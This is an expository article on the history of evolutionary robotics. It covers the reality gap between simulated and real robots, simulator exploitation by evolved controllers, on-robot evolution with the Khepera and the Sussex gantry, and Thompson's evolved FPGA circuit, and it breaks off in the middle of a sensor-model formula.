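# The reality gap in evolutionary robotics and minimal simulation with noise envelopes

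## Evolving robot controllers and the need for a simulator

Evolutionary robotics is a way of designing robots by artificial selection. A robot's controller is the program or neural network that turns its sensor readings into motor commands. The researcher writes a score for good behaviour, generates a population of random controllers, and breeds from those that score best, rather than writing the controller directly as an engineer normally would. The field took shape in the early 1990s, mostly at the University of Sussex in England, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and in Rome.

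Evolving a controller takes thousands of tests, which are slow to run on a physical robot. Most groups therefore evolved controllers in a simulator and then loaded the fittest onto the robot, a two-stage procedure that Meyer, Husbands and Harvey describe as usual in *Evolutionary Robotics*, a survey from the late 1990s. A controller that did well in the simulator could do badly on the robot. Researchers call this difference in behaviour the reality gap.

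### Why breed a controller at all

The Sussex group based its case for evolving controllers on complexity. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) considered the two ways people then built control systems by hand. Traditional roboticists divided the work by function, with separate modules for perceiving, planning and acting. The Sussex group thought the resulting systems were fragile and needed a great deal of computation. Rodney Brooks's group at MIT divided the work by behaviour. Each simple behaviour ran from sensor to motor, and once it worked, the engineers added another layer on top that could suppress or inhibit the layers below.

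Harvey and colleagues preferred the MIT approach but expected it to reach a limit too. A designer has to foresee how the modules will affect one another, both through their wiring and through the world, since a module that moves the robot changes what every other module senses. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of modules. If we count only pairs, five modules have 10 possible interactions, ten have 45 and twenty have 190.

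Evolution needs no such foresight. The experimenter has to be able to tell good behaviour from bad, but need not know how a controller might produce it. That is a real advantage, but the argument shows only that hand design gets hard, not that evolution copes better. To support the latter claim, Harvey and colleagues pointed to natural evolution as an existence proof, "given appropriate resources", and those resources are the problem. The group also became more careful. In a 1992 section heading, they wrote that interesting robots "are too difficult to design". Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) made the case at greater length in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, but they changed the heading to "may be too difficult to design" and declined to rule out manual design entirely.

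The motive in Lausanne was much the same. Floreano, Mondada and colleagues recall in *A.I. 101*, a later retrospective, that they also hoped evolution would use the physical interaction between robot and surroundings to arrive at much simpler neural circuits than engineers usually design.

### One evolutionary run

*Noise and The Reality Gap*, by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, describes a small example of the procedure, run at Sussex in the mid-1990s. The goal was for a small wheeled robot to cover ground without hitting things. The run started with 64 random genotypes, which are strings of values that each encode a controller. Each genotype had 30 slots, and each slot was either empty or defined one artificial neuron and its connections. Typically 10 to 12 slots were in use.

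The computer decodes a genotype into a neural network. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and, if the sum exceeds a threshold, produces an output that increases with the sum. Here the weights were whole numbers between −4 and 4, and the genotype also set the thresholds and the time delays on the connections. Some neurons read the sensors and others drive the wheels, and the network updates every tenth of a second. Connections may form loops, which makes the network *recurrent* and lets it retain some information about earlier inputs.

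Then comes the trial, one run of the controller from one starting position. Jakobi and colleagues gave each trial 20 simulated seconds from a random spot near the middle of a cluttered arena, and scored it as

F = V(1 − √D)

where V is the normalised sum of the wheel speeds and D is the size of the summed difference between the left and right wheels. A robot that drives fast and straight has a high V and a D near zero. One that always circles to the left builds up a large D, whereas one that turns left about as often as right does not, because the differences cancel. The formula leaves out obstacles altogether. In a cluttered arena it can afford to, since a robot that keeps bumping into things cannot stay fast and straight.

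Selection acts on the controller's fitness, here derived from the average of two trials. The method of combining trials affects how robust the evolved controllers are. In their 1992 simulations, Harvey and colleagues scored the same task by the average of several trials and by the worst of them. Selecting on the average gave a better average score but a poor and erratic worst-case score. When they selected on the worst trial, the two scores were close together and the controllers were far more robust.

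To select parents, Jakobi and colleagues laid the population out on a grid and paired each member with one of its eight immediate neighbours, with fitter neighbours more likely to be chosen. Crossover, applied at a rate of 0.8, combined parts of both parents' genotypes in the child. Mutation then altered each piece of information with a probability of 0.05 and occasionally added or deleted a neuron or a link. The child replaced one of the neighbours, most probably an unfit one. This cycle repeated until the run reached 1,000 fitness evaluations, about fifteen times the population size. Many other experimenters replaced the whole population at once in each generation, but both methods follow the same principle and are called genetic algorithms.

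This procedure does not require neural networks. Brooks had proposed evolving programs in a high-level language. Harvey and colleagues objected that large, meaningful building blocks carry the designer's prejudices and make fitness change abruptly from one genotype to the next, whereas selection works best when small mutations have small effects. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, likewise favoured networks because small changes in a network usually produce small changes in behaviour, "at least for feed-forward architectures" (networks without loops).

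For the Sussex networks, which were full of loops, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) reported in *Seeing the Light* that, with their encoding, crossing two promising but unlike genotypes almost always produced a useless controller. Two of their runs from random populations had made little progress after 15 generations. They then picked one individual whose behaviour looked interesting, filled the population with copies of it, and twice obtained very fit controllers in fewer than 10 generations. They cautioned that two runs prove little, but the result suggests that mutation produced most of the improvement.

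### The Khepera and the gantry robot

The Khepera, one of two robots that recur throughout this literature, is a round, two-wheeled robot from Lausanne. It is 5.8 cm across and 3 cm high, and weighs about 70 grams. Its eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back, detect nearby objects and, in another mode, measure ambient light. It is small enough to run on a desk with a cable to a computer, and it can crash into walls for weeks without breaking. Meyer and colleagues credit it with the field's rapid growth, because many laboratories could afford one and repeat each other's experiments on the same type of robot.

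The Sussex gantry robot was built because vision is hard to simulate. As Harvey and colleagues describe it, a cylinder about 15 cm wide hangs from a platform that motors move along rails in two directions. Inside the cylinder, a camera points down at a tilted mirror, which swivels to match the robot's heading. The robot has no wheels, but its neural network outputs speeds A and B for a left and a right wheel. A separate computer converts these into motion, moving the platform along the heading at a speed proportional to A + B and turning the mirror at a rate proportional to A − B. A second computer runs the network, and a third processes the images. The network receives only the average brightness of a few circular patches of the image, each on a scale from 0 to 15. The genotype sets the size and position of these patches as well as the wiring of the network.

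The gantry is thus partly a simulator, since it uses real light but simulates the wheels. Harvey and colleagues noticed this when controllers kept making jittery turns on the spot. They had programmed the platform to speed up and slow down gradually, as a heavy robot would, but had let the mirror turn instantly.

### People and dates, 1991 to 1998

Researchers had discussed evolving real robots before 1991, including in a 1987 workshop paper and a 1988 MIT bachelor's thesis, but had no practical results. In 1991 the Sussex researchers, with partners in Paris and Brussels, made evolution central to a research proposal called PRANCE, and Brooks independently presented his own scheme at the first European Conference on Artificial Life in Paris. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff published their first simulated runs in 1992, and the Khepera robot followed in 1993. In the spring of 1994 two teams reported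 controllers that had evolved on physical machines. Dario Floreano, then in Trieste, and Francesco Mondada of Lausanne used the Khepera, and the Sussex group used the gantry. *How to Evolve Autonomous Robots* (Nolfi, Floreano and colleagues, 1994) compared three approaches to developing neural controllers, with real robots as the final test of each. Stefano Nolfi worked in Rome, where Domenico Parisi and Orazio Miglino were also evolving controllers in simulation for use on real robots. Nick Jakobi, a Sussex research student, published his study of simulator noise with Husbands and Harvey in 1995, and in 1997 set out a theory of which simulators can be trusted in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*. By 1998 he had applied the theory to an eight-legged walking robot, as described in his *Running Across the Reality Gap*.

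### What a run costs in time

Jakobi and colleagues' run for obstacle avoidance was short, with 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials each. On a real Khepera, the trials would take 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, not counting the time needed to carry the robot back to a starting point. In simulation on a Sun SPARC-10 workstation, the whole run took about 40 minutes, some 17 times faster. A light-seeking run with the same number of trials took about an hour because light takes more computation to simulate. The full study needed fifteen runs of each kind, which amounts to about 25 hours of computing, compared with about two weeks of continuous driving on a real robot.

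Returning the robot to its starting position also takes substantial time. On the gantry, a generation of 30 controllers took about an hour and a half, or three minutes per controller, of which the four trials took at most 100 seconds.

A two-week run is tolerable, so the case for simulation rests on longer runs. Jakobi put the typical run at hundreds of thousands of evaluations. At 40 seconds each, 100,000 evaluations would take 46 days on a Khepera, while the SPARC-10 would finish in under three days. According to figures Jakobi cites, Floreano and Mondada's run on a real robot took 39 minutes per generation, or 65 hours for 100 generations. Jakobi wondered about behaviours that might need thousands or even millions of generations. At that rate, a thousand generations would take 27 days and a million would take 74 years.

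These larger figures are partly a forecast. The Sussex simulations of 1992 used 40 genotypes over 50 generations, or 2,000 evaluations, far fewer than hundreds of thousands. The behaviours evolved by 1994 were simple enough that a patient laboratory could do without a simulator, and two laboratories had done so. Time becomes a serious problem with the harder behaviours that were supposed to justify using evolution.

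The simulator's speed also varies, because a computer gets through 20 simulated seconds quickly only if there is little to compute. Harvey and colleagues found that evaluations on the gantry, with a real camera, took less than ten times as long as their earlier simulations of vision in a very plain arena. Adding objects to the scene would slow the simulation but not the gantry. In 1998 Jakobi wrote that evolution on real robots might take "years rather than days", but that a simulator detailed enough to be trusted might be so slow to run, and take so long to build, that it offered no advantage.

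### What can go wrong in the move to the robot

Moving a controller from the simulator to the real robot is called transfer, and it succeeds if the behaviour carries over. In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues judged this by giving each controller marks out of ten for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. Two years later Jakobi asked only whether the robot reliably did the job. A robot that avoids obstacles by a different route than it took in simulation would lose marks under the 1995 standard but pass the later one. The later standard is easier to meet and makes more sense for anyone who wants a working robot.

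Some controllers fail to transfer simply because the simulator is inaccurate. For example, the simulated wheels may respond a little faster than the real ones, so the robot oversteers. Simulator exploitation is a worse failure, in which a controller scores well by relying on some feature of the simulator that reality lacks. This need not be a rare accident, because selection depends only on the score, not on how the controller achieved it.

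An episode on the gantry shows how easily this happens. A software error, which Harvey and colleagues discovered only later, switched off all the robot's touch sensors and made the neuron that should have received one of the touch signals a source of random noise. When the group examined the best target-following network, they found that it depended on this neuron. The noise fed a pair of feedback loops that kept the robot turning on the spot until something white came into view. This did no harm on the gantry, because the fault was present both during evolution and in the final tests. If the fault had existed only in a simulator, the controller would have earned the same high fitness, and the experimenters would have seen no sign of trouble until they put it on a robot with working touch sensors.

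## Brooks's warning about programs evolved in simulation

Rodney Brooks predicted this problem at the Paris conference in December 1991, before anyone had reported evolving a controller and running it on a real robot. *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (Brooks 1991; proceedings published in 1992) gave two reasons for distrusting simulation. Researchers who never check their work against a robot will work on problems that real robots do not have. And programs that work well in simulation will, with "near certainty", fail on real robots, because real sensors and motors behave so differently from simulated ones.

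A simulated world can therefore be too hard in some ways and too easy in others. Brooks gave examples of both, but he was not trying to discredit evolution. A year earlier, *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) had listed the automatic construction of robot behaviours among the problems his approach had to solve soon. The second half of the Paris paper set out a plan for constructing them by evolution.

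### Why Brooks built whole robots

Brooks had been building mobile robots at MIT since late 1984, in reaction to the traditional approach, which separated perceiving, planning and acting. Shakey, the best-known traditional robot, dates from the late 1960s and planned inside a model of its surroundings. Brooks (1991) pointed out in *Intelligence Without Reason* that this design lets people study planning without a robot, or even without any data from one.

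In Brooks's experience, once a program was put on a robot, puzzles that had seemed to call for symbolic reasoning tended not to come up, while problems of perception and action that had looked trivial became major hurdles. He wrote that with a physical robot there is "no room for cheating", by which he meant fooling oneself. He conceded in a footnote that a researcher can still make the robot's surroundings artificially simple, and that it may be very hard to notice when this has become self-delusion.

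Brooks called one form of wasted effort "puzzlitis". Researchers try to prove that a system is general by making it solve the most obscure case they can think of. He objected that such cases are very unlikely in practice, and that the extra machinery needed to solve them makes the system more complex and less robust.

The MIT robots worked in ordinary offices, and Brooks wanted them to keep working when visitors walked past, someone moved the furniture, or their sensors drifted out of calibration. Herbert, a robot that collected empty soda cans, shows how heavily their programs relied on physical events. The part of the program that found cans drove the robot until the arm was in front of a can, but sent no message to the part that controlled the arm. The arm's routines monitored the wheels and started work once the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared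 beam between them, so Herbert would take a can that a person handed to it.

A program like this can be small because physical events carry the messages, but it works only if those events happen as they do on the real machine. A simulator in which the wheels never quite stop, or the beam breaks too early, would be a bad place to develop it. Evolved controllers have the same weakness, as became clear later when a network on the Sussex gantry came to rely on a software fault.

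As a further safeguard, Brooks's group tested each new layer of a control system on the robot as they added it. Brooks compared this to natural evolution, except that his group had "a gentle debugging process available". Someone watching a robot hit a table leg can see what is wrong, whereas a genetic algorithm in a simulator receives only a score.

### Grid worlds, echoes and carpets

Brooks's clearest target was the grid world, a simulation in which the robot moves exactly one square at a time on something like a chessboard, and its sensors correctly report what the next square contains. Real rooms aren't divided into squares, and a real robot never has fully reliable information about where it is or what is in front of it. Much of its task is to cope with that uncertainty.

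Grid worlds also create difficulties of their own. Suppose two simulated robots run the same program and reach the same square at exactly the same moment. If each gives way to the other, both wait, both try again at the next tick, and neither ever gets through. A researcher could spend a long time devising rules to break such deadlocks. Real robots hardly need such rules, because small differences, such as a slightly faster motor or a slipping wheel, keep them from arriving at exactly the same moment.

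Sensors, by contrast, work worse in reality than in the simulation. A sonar sensor sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo. This doesn't always give the distance to the nearest object, as people tend to assume, because a pulse that meets a smooth wall at a shallow angle can glance off, hit something else and return late. The robot then mistakes a nearby wall for open space. Odometry, which estimates how far a robot has travelled by counting the turns of its wheels, has a similar problem because the distance covered per turn depends on the carpet.

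Both errors are more systematic than random. The sonar may give the same false reading every time from the same spot and angle, and the odometry may stay wrong in the same direction for as long as the robot is on that carpet. A simulator that added a little randomness to the true distance would miss both errors.

Brooks noticed that noise can help a robot as well as hinder it, and that a simulated world can be more brittle than the real one because noise smooths reality. In a simulator without noise, the same situation always leads to the same result, so a robot that enters a corner may turn left, meet one wall, turn right, meet the other, and repeat this forever. In a real corner, no two turns are quite equal, so the robot has some chance of getting out.

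A simulator without noise can skew selection by giving a very low score to a controller that would have worked on a real robot, and a perfect score to one that gets through every gap with no margin for error.

### Koza's wall-following program

Brooks also discussed a program that John Koza had evolved to steer a robot along the wall of an irregular room. Koza used genetic programming, a method he had developed in which the computer breeds programs directly by exchanging pieces of code between them. *Evolution of a subsumption architecture that performs a wall following task* (Koza, 1994) is a later publication of the work, which Brooks was already discussing in 1991. A human programmer had previously written such a program in Brooks's layered style for Toto, an MIT robot with a ring of twelve sonars. Brooks remarked that Koza's evolved program relied a little on the simplicity of its simulated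 world.

Ebner's *Evolution of a control architecture for a mobile robot* describes the set-up that the program might have relied on. The program could read twelve sonar distances, the smallest of the twelve, and two constants, which were the minimum safe distance and the preferred distance from the wall. It could only move 30 cm forward, move 40 cm back, or turn 30 degrees to the left or right. Every evaluation started from exactly the same position.

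The simulated robot turns in fixed steps of 30 degrees, so it has only twelve possible headings. If its twelve sonars were evenly spaced, they were also 30 degrees apart, and each turn on the spot would shift every reading by exactly one sensor. A real robot never turns that precisely, so a program that relied on this match would go wrong on a real robot.

The single starting position is another possible explanation, since the program had to cope only with the path that began there. Ebner later evolved programs for a similar task and got more programs that succeeded when each fitness evaluation included more trials. With one trial per evaluation, 20 simulated runs of evolution produced 2 programs that could get around without hitting a wall. With two trials they produced 6, and with three they produced 8.

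Koza worked only in simulation, so Brooks was judging a program that had not been tested on a robot, and his remark does not demonstrate a failure. His phrase "a little" also leaves open the possibility that the program would have worked on one. Still, the remark is an early warning about simulator exploitation, and it concerned an actual evolved program.

### What Brooks wanted from a simulator

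Brooks still did not reject simulation outright. In the mid-1980s he had developed the control system of Allen, his first robot, partly in a simulator. The simulator modelled sonar beams that could bounce off several walls, and it added random errors of up to 5 per cent to every turn and forward movement. He thought at the time that any less realistic simulation led to incorrect control programs.

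His plan for evolution gave him a new reason to want one. Brooks estimated that, to compete with hand-written programs, evolution would have to produce programs ten to a hundred times more complex than any yet evolved in any field. He proposed to evolve them in a special high-level language called GEN. According to Harvey and colleagues, a computer would translate GEN into the language Brooks's group already used for its robots, and then into a network of simple state machines.

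Brooks also looked for ways to narrow the search. Animal bodies and nervous systems evolved together, so control of a complicated body never had to evolve from scratch, but a robot has all its sensors and motors from the start. Brooks hoped to recover some of the animals' advantage and to use regularities in the robot's body. A six-legged robot has six similar legs, so it would be wasteful to evolve control of each leg separately.

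Even a reduced search would take many evaluations, so Brooks accepted that many of them would have to be run in simulation. He suggested how to make the simulator less misleading.

One suggestion was to put enough variance into the simulator that a successful program would need adaptive elements, meaning parts that adjust themselves while the robot is running. In the carpet example, if a turn of the wheels always carries the simulated robot the same distance, evolution can build that distance into the program as a constant. If the distance changes from one trial to the next, a constant will often be wrong, and a program that corrects itself as it runs will score better. That program might also work on a carpet that was never simulated.

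The other suggestion was to evolve the simulator's settings as well, and to score each version by how closely it matched the real robot. This would need data from the robot, though far less than evolving every controller on it would. Later researchers developed several ways of correcting a simulator from real trials.

Brooks had not yet followed his own advice very far. The simulator he described in 1991 had no explicit sensor noise, which made it less realistic in that respect than the one he had used for Allen, and he had no transfer results to report. His "near certainty" came from years of programming robots by hand, and its strength depends on which simulators he meant. It is hard to dispute for grid worlds, but for a simulator carefully fitted to one particular robot it was a forecast that nobody had the data to check.

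### The Sussex reply

The Sussex group replied in July 1992 and agreed with much of what Brooks had said. Harvey and colleagues recommended simulation for the time being because it was faster, but had "strong doubts about its long term viability". They added a set of working rules for keeping a simulator close to reality.

They wanted experimenters to test evolved controllers on the real robot at regular intervals and correct any serious discrepancy in the simulator. Experimenters should base the behaviour of the simulated sensors and motors on measurements from the robot. If that was not accurate enough, they could combine hardware with software by feeding simulated signals into a real sensor or motor and recording the response. The simulated surroundings should be varied, unstructured and changing, since a controller that has coped with many environments is more likely to be robust than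 one exposed to a single tidy environment. "Above all", the simulator had to include noise at every level.

The group also described the task as smaller than Brooks had. They wrote, "It is not our world that is being simulated, but the robot's." If a robot has only whiskers and bumpers, its simulator has to model collisions accurately but doesn't need to model what the room looks like. This helps a lot with simple robots, but less as their sensors improve.

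The group also thought that evolving noise-tolerant neural networks would make a perfectly accurate simulator unnecessary, because the networks could treat mismatches between the simulator and the world as more noise, provided that the differences were "not too big". They considered this an advantage over Brooks's programs, because a neural network can represent a physical system, in which one expects noise at many points, whereas noise in the middle of a high-level program is hard to justify. Brooks had said that noise smooths a robot's world. The group believed that it also helped the search by blurring the differences in fitness between similar controllers, so that evolution faced fewer sudden drops.

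The argument is weakest where it treats discrepancies as noise. Random errors tend to cancel out over time, but if a simulated wheel always turns 3 per cent too far, the error builds up. A network that tolerates plenty of jitter can still drift into the wall as a result. The qualifier "not too big" covers this case in a sense, but the group could not yet say what size of discrepancy was too big.

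Random errors can have a structure that a simulator leaves out. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* compares real light sensors with typical simulated ones. On the real robot, the readings of two sensors rose and fell together, with a correlation of 98 per cent in the darker of two conditions and 76 per cent in the brighter. If a simulator gives each sensor independent noise, a controller can remove much of it by averaging the readings, but averaging helps far less on a robot whose sensors err together.

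The Sussex simulator of 1992 followed some of the group's rules. It modelled a real robot that the university's engineering department had built, with two driven wheels, whiskers and bumpers. The effects of a collision depended on the robot's speed, its angle of approach and the shape of the obstacle, and the group based them on observations of the real system. They added noise to the robot's movement and to every artificial neuron, so the same inputs gave slightly different outputs each time.

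In one experiment the robot always started from the same place, facing the same way, as Koza's had, and its score depended on how far away it got. Because of the noise, it still met different situations on each run, so the group's method of scoring a robot by its worst run still covered some variety.

The group also updated the network about a hundred times at each step of the simulation, varying the number so that the regular rhythm of the computer's clock would not distort the behaviour. This is a small version of Brooks's deadlock problem, since perfectly regular timing is another feature of programs that robots lack.

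The group had not yet calibrated its simulation directly against the real robot, as the first of its own rules required. That work belonged to a second phase of the project, which was only beginning. Neither Brooks's warning nor the group's reply was therefore supported by results from transferring evolved programs to a real robot. The group first tested its advice about noise three years later, on a Khepera.

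Harvey and colleagues doubted simulation's long-term prospects mainly because of vision. Simulating a medium-resolution camera with some motion-detection processing was "painfully slow" on the computers of 1992, and more sophisticated robots in more dynamic surroundings would make it slower still. They concluded that researchers would need a way to test many generations of controllers in the real world. They had already started work on one in a further phase of the project, which would evolve visually guided behaviour without simulation.

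## Evolving controllers on the real robot

Evolving a controller on the robot itself leaves no simulator for it to exploit. Floreano and Mondada also argued that a simulation limits in advance what a robot can encounter and leaves out malfunctions and failed components. They doubted that simulation was always cheaper, since a realistic simulator could occupy specialised programmers for months.

Even so, in 1994 they found hardly any cases of researchers evolving controllers on physical robots. They thought this was because most robots, unlike the Khepera, were too fragile to run for days while bumping into things.

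### Obstacle avoidance on a Khepera

The robot drove around a closed corridor in a box of about 80 by 50 cm. The corridor was 8 to 12 cm wide, at most about twice the width of the robot. Floreano and Mondada scored each controller as

Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

where V and Δv measure speed and the difference between the wheels, much as in the Sussex formula for the same task. The last factor rewards staying away from walls, since i is the reading, from 0 to 1, of whichever proximity sensor is most active. The robot can measure all three quantities itself, so nobody has to watch it and no camera has to track it.

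The neural network was small, with eight sensors feeding directly into two motor neurons. Connections among the motor neurons let the previous command influence the next one. Each of the 80 controllers in a generation issued 80 motor commands of 300 milliseconds, for a total of 24 seconds. The robot then drove at random speeds for 5 seconds so that the next controller would not start where the previous one had stopped. Each test therefore took 29 seconds, which accounts for the 39 minutes per generation. The full run of 100 generations tested 8,000 controllers.

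In the first generations most controllers spun on the spot. The best ones moved straight ahead at about 2 mm per second, and whether they hit a wall depended largely on where they started. By about generation 50 the best controllers drove smoothly around the whole corridor without touching the walls, and after that they only got faster. Floreano and Mondada obtained the same result in many runs.

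The evolved behaviour fitted the hardware in ways the researchers had not specified. The Khepera can drive at 80 mm per second, but the best controllers never exceeded 48, even when a run continued to generation 200. The sensors and motors updated only every 300 milliseconds, so a robot at full speed would cover 24 mm between updates, a long way in such a narrow corridor. The robot also rolls equally well in both directions, but in every run the successful controllers drove with the side that carries six of the eight sensors in front. Those that drove the other way got stuck in corners and soon died out.

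Floreano and Mondada compared the result with a standard hand-designed controller, in which an active sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the opposite wheel. That design stalls when sensors on the left and right are equally active. The best evolved controllers did not stall, because their motor commands also depended on what the robot had just been doing.

### Visual tasks on the gantry

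For their first task on the gantry, Harvey and colleagues put a strip of white paper 150 cm wide on one wall of a dark arena. Each controller ran four trials, starting in a distant corner and facing a different way each time. Its score in a trial was the sum of its distances from the opposite wall at 20 moments over about 25 seconds, and its fitness was the worst of the four scores.

This rule also saved time. A score could only grow during a trial, so the program could stop a later trial once its score passed that of an earlier one, since it could no longer be the worst. Controllers that had not moved in the first third of a trial immediately got zero.

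After 12 generations on this task, the group replaced the strip with a target 22 cm wide. Six generations later, it had a controller that found the target from widely varying starting points. The controller also coped with smaller targets, differently shaped ones and a white cylinder pushed around the arena. A run that used only the small target took 15 generations to produce high scores, and its best controllers did much worse on these extra tests. Because it had done so few runs, the group did not claim that starting with the easier task was generally better.

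They then put up a white triangle and a white rectangle and rewarded controllers for approaching the triangle. After about 15 more generations, controllers succeeded from all four starting positions. The fittest used the brightness of only two patches of the image. The robot drove straight ahead when patch 2 was bright and patch 1 was dark, and turned otherwise. Close to the rectangle, both patches became bright and the robot turned away. Close to the triangle, both could also become bright, but a slight turn darkened patch 1 again, so the robot continued in almost its original direction.

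### The cost of real trials

Jakobi gives a time of 36 hours for the triangle task, which is comparable to the 65 hours of the Khepera run. Faster computers would have saved little time. Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, estimate that computation may account for less than 5 per cent of the time in such experiments. The robot spends the rest moving and sending signals.

A run also has to continue unattended. On the Khepera, the random driving between controllers took nearly 7 of the 39 minutes in each generation. On the gantry, motors returned the robot to a known position after every trial, and a supervising program tracked its location to calculate the score but didn't pass that information to the controller. A free-moving robot has no gantry, so scoring its distance from a target requires another way to locate it.

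Power and wear add to the difficulty. A light overhead cable with rotating contacts linked the Khepera to its workstation, so it did not depend on batteries. Jakobi pointed out that such a cable is not always possible, and that continuous battering breaks machines. Even if nothing breaks, a worn wheel can gradually make a robot pull to one side. Floreano and Urzelai note that selection can compensate for this if the score measures what the robot achieves rather than how its controller works internally. The robot itself still changes slightly over a long run.

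In *Challenges in Evolving Controllers for Physical Robots*, Mataric and Cliff (1996) asked whether the approach was feasible. According to Jakobi, they cited the Khepera run as an example of how slow the approach was, but doubted that carefully validated simulators would stay faster as tasks became more complicated.

At the Khepera's pace, 1,000 generations would take 27 days with one trial per controller, or about 107 days with four trials each, as on the gantry. Both figures assume 24-second trials, which are probably too short for many harder tasks.

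Floreano and Mondada got somewhat further on a real robot. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, they evolved a Khepera that returned periodically to a battery charger. Meyer and colleagues explain that the battery was simulated. It lost a fixed amount of charge at each step and refilled instantly when the robot crossed a black patch on the floor. The score rewarded only speed and avoiding obstacles, but a robot stopped scoring once its battery was empty, so controllers that returned to the charger in time had an advantage.

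To save time, Watson et al. (2002) proposed evaluating controllers on a large number of real robots in parallel. With ten robots and no overhead, the Khepera's 65 hours would fall to six and a half.

The basic limitation remains, however. The 2021 article *Real-World Robot Evolution* still describes sample efficiency, the improvement a method gets from each test, as the core concern. In *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding*, Lee, Yosinski and colleagues obtained the fastest gaits for a particular legged robot by evolving them in simulation first. An earlier attempt to use the same method directly on the robot had given unimpressive results.

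### Physical details that controllers can exploit

Controllers evolved on a real robot can still rely on features of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. Some of the gantry controllers used visual features other than the target. When Harvey and colleagues started the robot from new positions or moved the target, these controllers tended to chase spots of light reflected on the walls.

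Daylight caused a similar failure. Controllers that evolved by day did not work well under artificial light at night, and vice versa. Each evaluation lasted only about three minutes, so none tested a controller in both conditions. The group shielded the gantry from daylight and planned to later vary the lighting within each trial. Shielding made the experiment more repeatable but would not make a controller more tolerant of daylight.

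Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, showed that evolution can exploit very fine physical details. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), he evolved an electronic circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections can be set by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. It had no clock and could use only 100 cells. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, a delay far shorter than the period of either tone.

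Thompson tested every circuit on the chip itself. Each evaluation consisted of ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage during each tone, and the fitness was

f = (1/10) |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀|

where S₁ and S₁₀ are the summed readings for the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1 per cent, but they mattered. The integrator read the two frequencies slightly differently, so if both constants were 1, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output earned a small positive score. Selection then got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson set the constants so that they scored zero.

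The run used a population of 50 for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about 4,100 the last occasional spikes had disappeared.

To find out which cells the final circuit needed, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept the change whenever performance did not drop. Only 32 cells remained. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suggested that they might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish the mechanism. A controller evolved in a simulator of the chip's logic could not have used such effects, because the simulator would have left them out.

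The circuit depended on temperature as well. The chip had been at about 31 ± 5 °C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

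Thompson then loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The previously fittest circuit lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, about seven hours of testing, evolution had restored perfect performance. Thompson expected differences between chips to cause trouble too, but did not test a second chip in this experiment. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) later reported that the frequencies of oscillators evolved by Bell Labs researchers changed with both temperature and the piece of silicon used.

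### Varying the robot and the room

Testing controllers on one real robot avoids dependence on a simulator but makes the results depend on that robot and its surroundings. This matters more for some tasks than for others. Floreano and Mondada tried some of their best Khepera controllers among new objects, in full sunlight, in other rooms and on other Kheperas, whose sensors responded slightly differently. All of the controllers still avoided the obstacles. Floreano and Mondada gave no detailed scores for these tests, but the result shows that a controller evolved on one robot can work on others.

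The task probably helped, because a robot that turns away from whatever its proximity sensors detect can correct small errors as it goes. The random driving between evaluations had also given the controllers varied starting points. Floreano and Urzelai describe a larger change, moving a Khepera population to the Koala, a bigger robot with different sensors. The population needed further evolution on the new robot, but it adapted quickly.

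Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different manufacturing batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on its performance across all of them. A circuit that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would do badly on the others. Thompson did not promise success, since ten chips cannot cover every possible combination of conditions, but thought general solutions could be made easier for evolution to find than specialised ones.

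Ten chips can run side by side on a bench, so the scheme would not slow evolution down. It is more demanding with robots. A laboratory with ten Kheperas can test ten controllers at once and finish ten times sooner, or it can test every controller on all ten robots and take as long as it would with one. Varying the room adds more trials, because each controller must be tested in enough different conditions for its score to reflect them. A simulator can change the lighting or the response of a wheel between trials with almost no extra time or effort, if someone has modelled them.

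## Calibrated simulators and the right amount of noise

By 1995 the Sussex group had fitted a simulator of the Khepera to measurements from the real robot, and could test the advice about noise it had been giving since 1992. Jakobi and colleagues evolved controllers in three versions of this simulator that differed only in the amount of noise. They then ran the controllers on a Khepera and judged how closely each one's real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. The match was best when the simulated noise was about as large as the noise on the robot.

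Jakobi and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts at transfer, which had mixed results. Controllers evolved in a very crude model of a Lego robot behaved quite differently on the real one. Mondada and Verschure had trained a Khepera network in a simulator without noise. On the real robot it behaved similarly but less robustly, and it needed far more learning steps. Adrian Thompson had more success using a rough sonar simulation with added noise. Yamauchi and Beer had used a manufacturer's simulator to evolve controllers that recognised landmarks, and these worked almost as well on the real robot. The attempts differed in robot, task, simulator and noise, so nobody could tell from them how much the noise mattered.

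### Fitting the simulator to the robot

Jakobi and colleagues decided what to model largely by intuition and some early trials. They included the distance from a sensor to the nearest object but not the height of objects. They wrote equations from elementary physics, recorded what the real sensors and wheels did in known situations, and set the constants in the equations to the values that best fitted the recordings.

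For each infrared sensor, the program traces ten rays fanned out over 180 degrees and adds up their contributions:

I = Σ cos θᵢ (a/dᵢ² + b), summed over the ten rays

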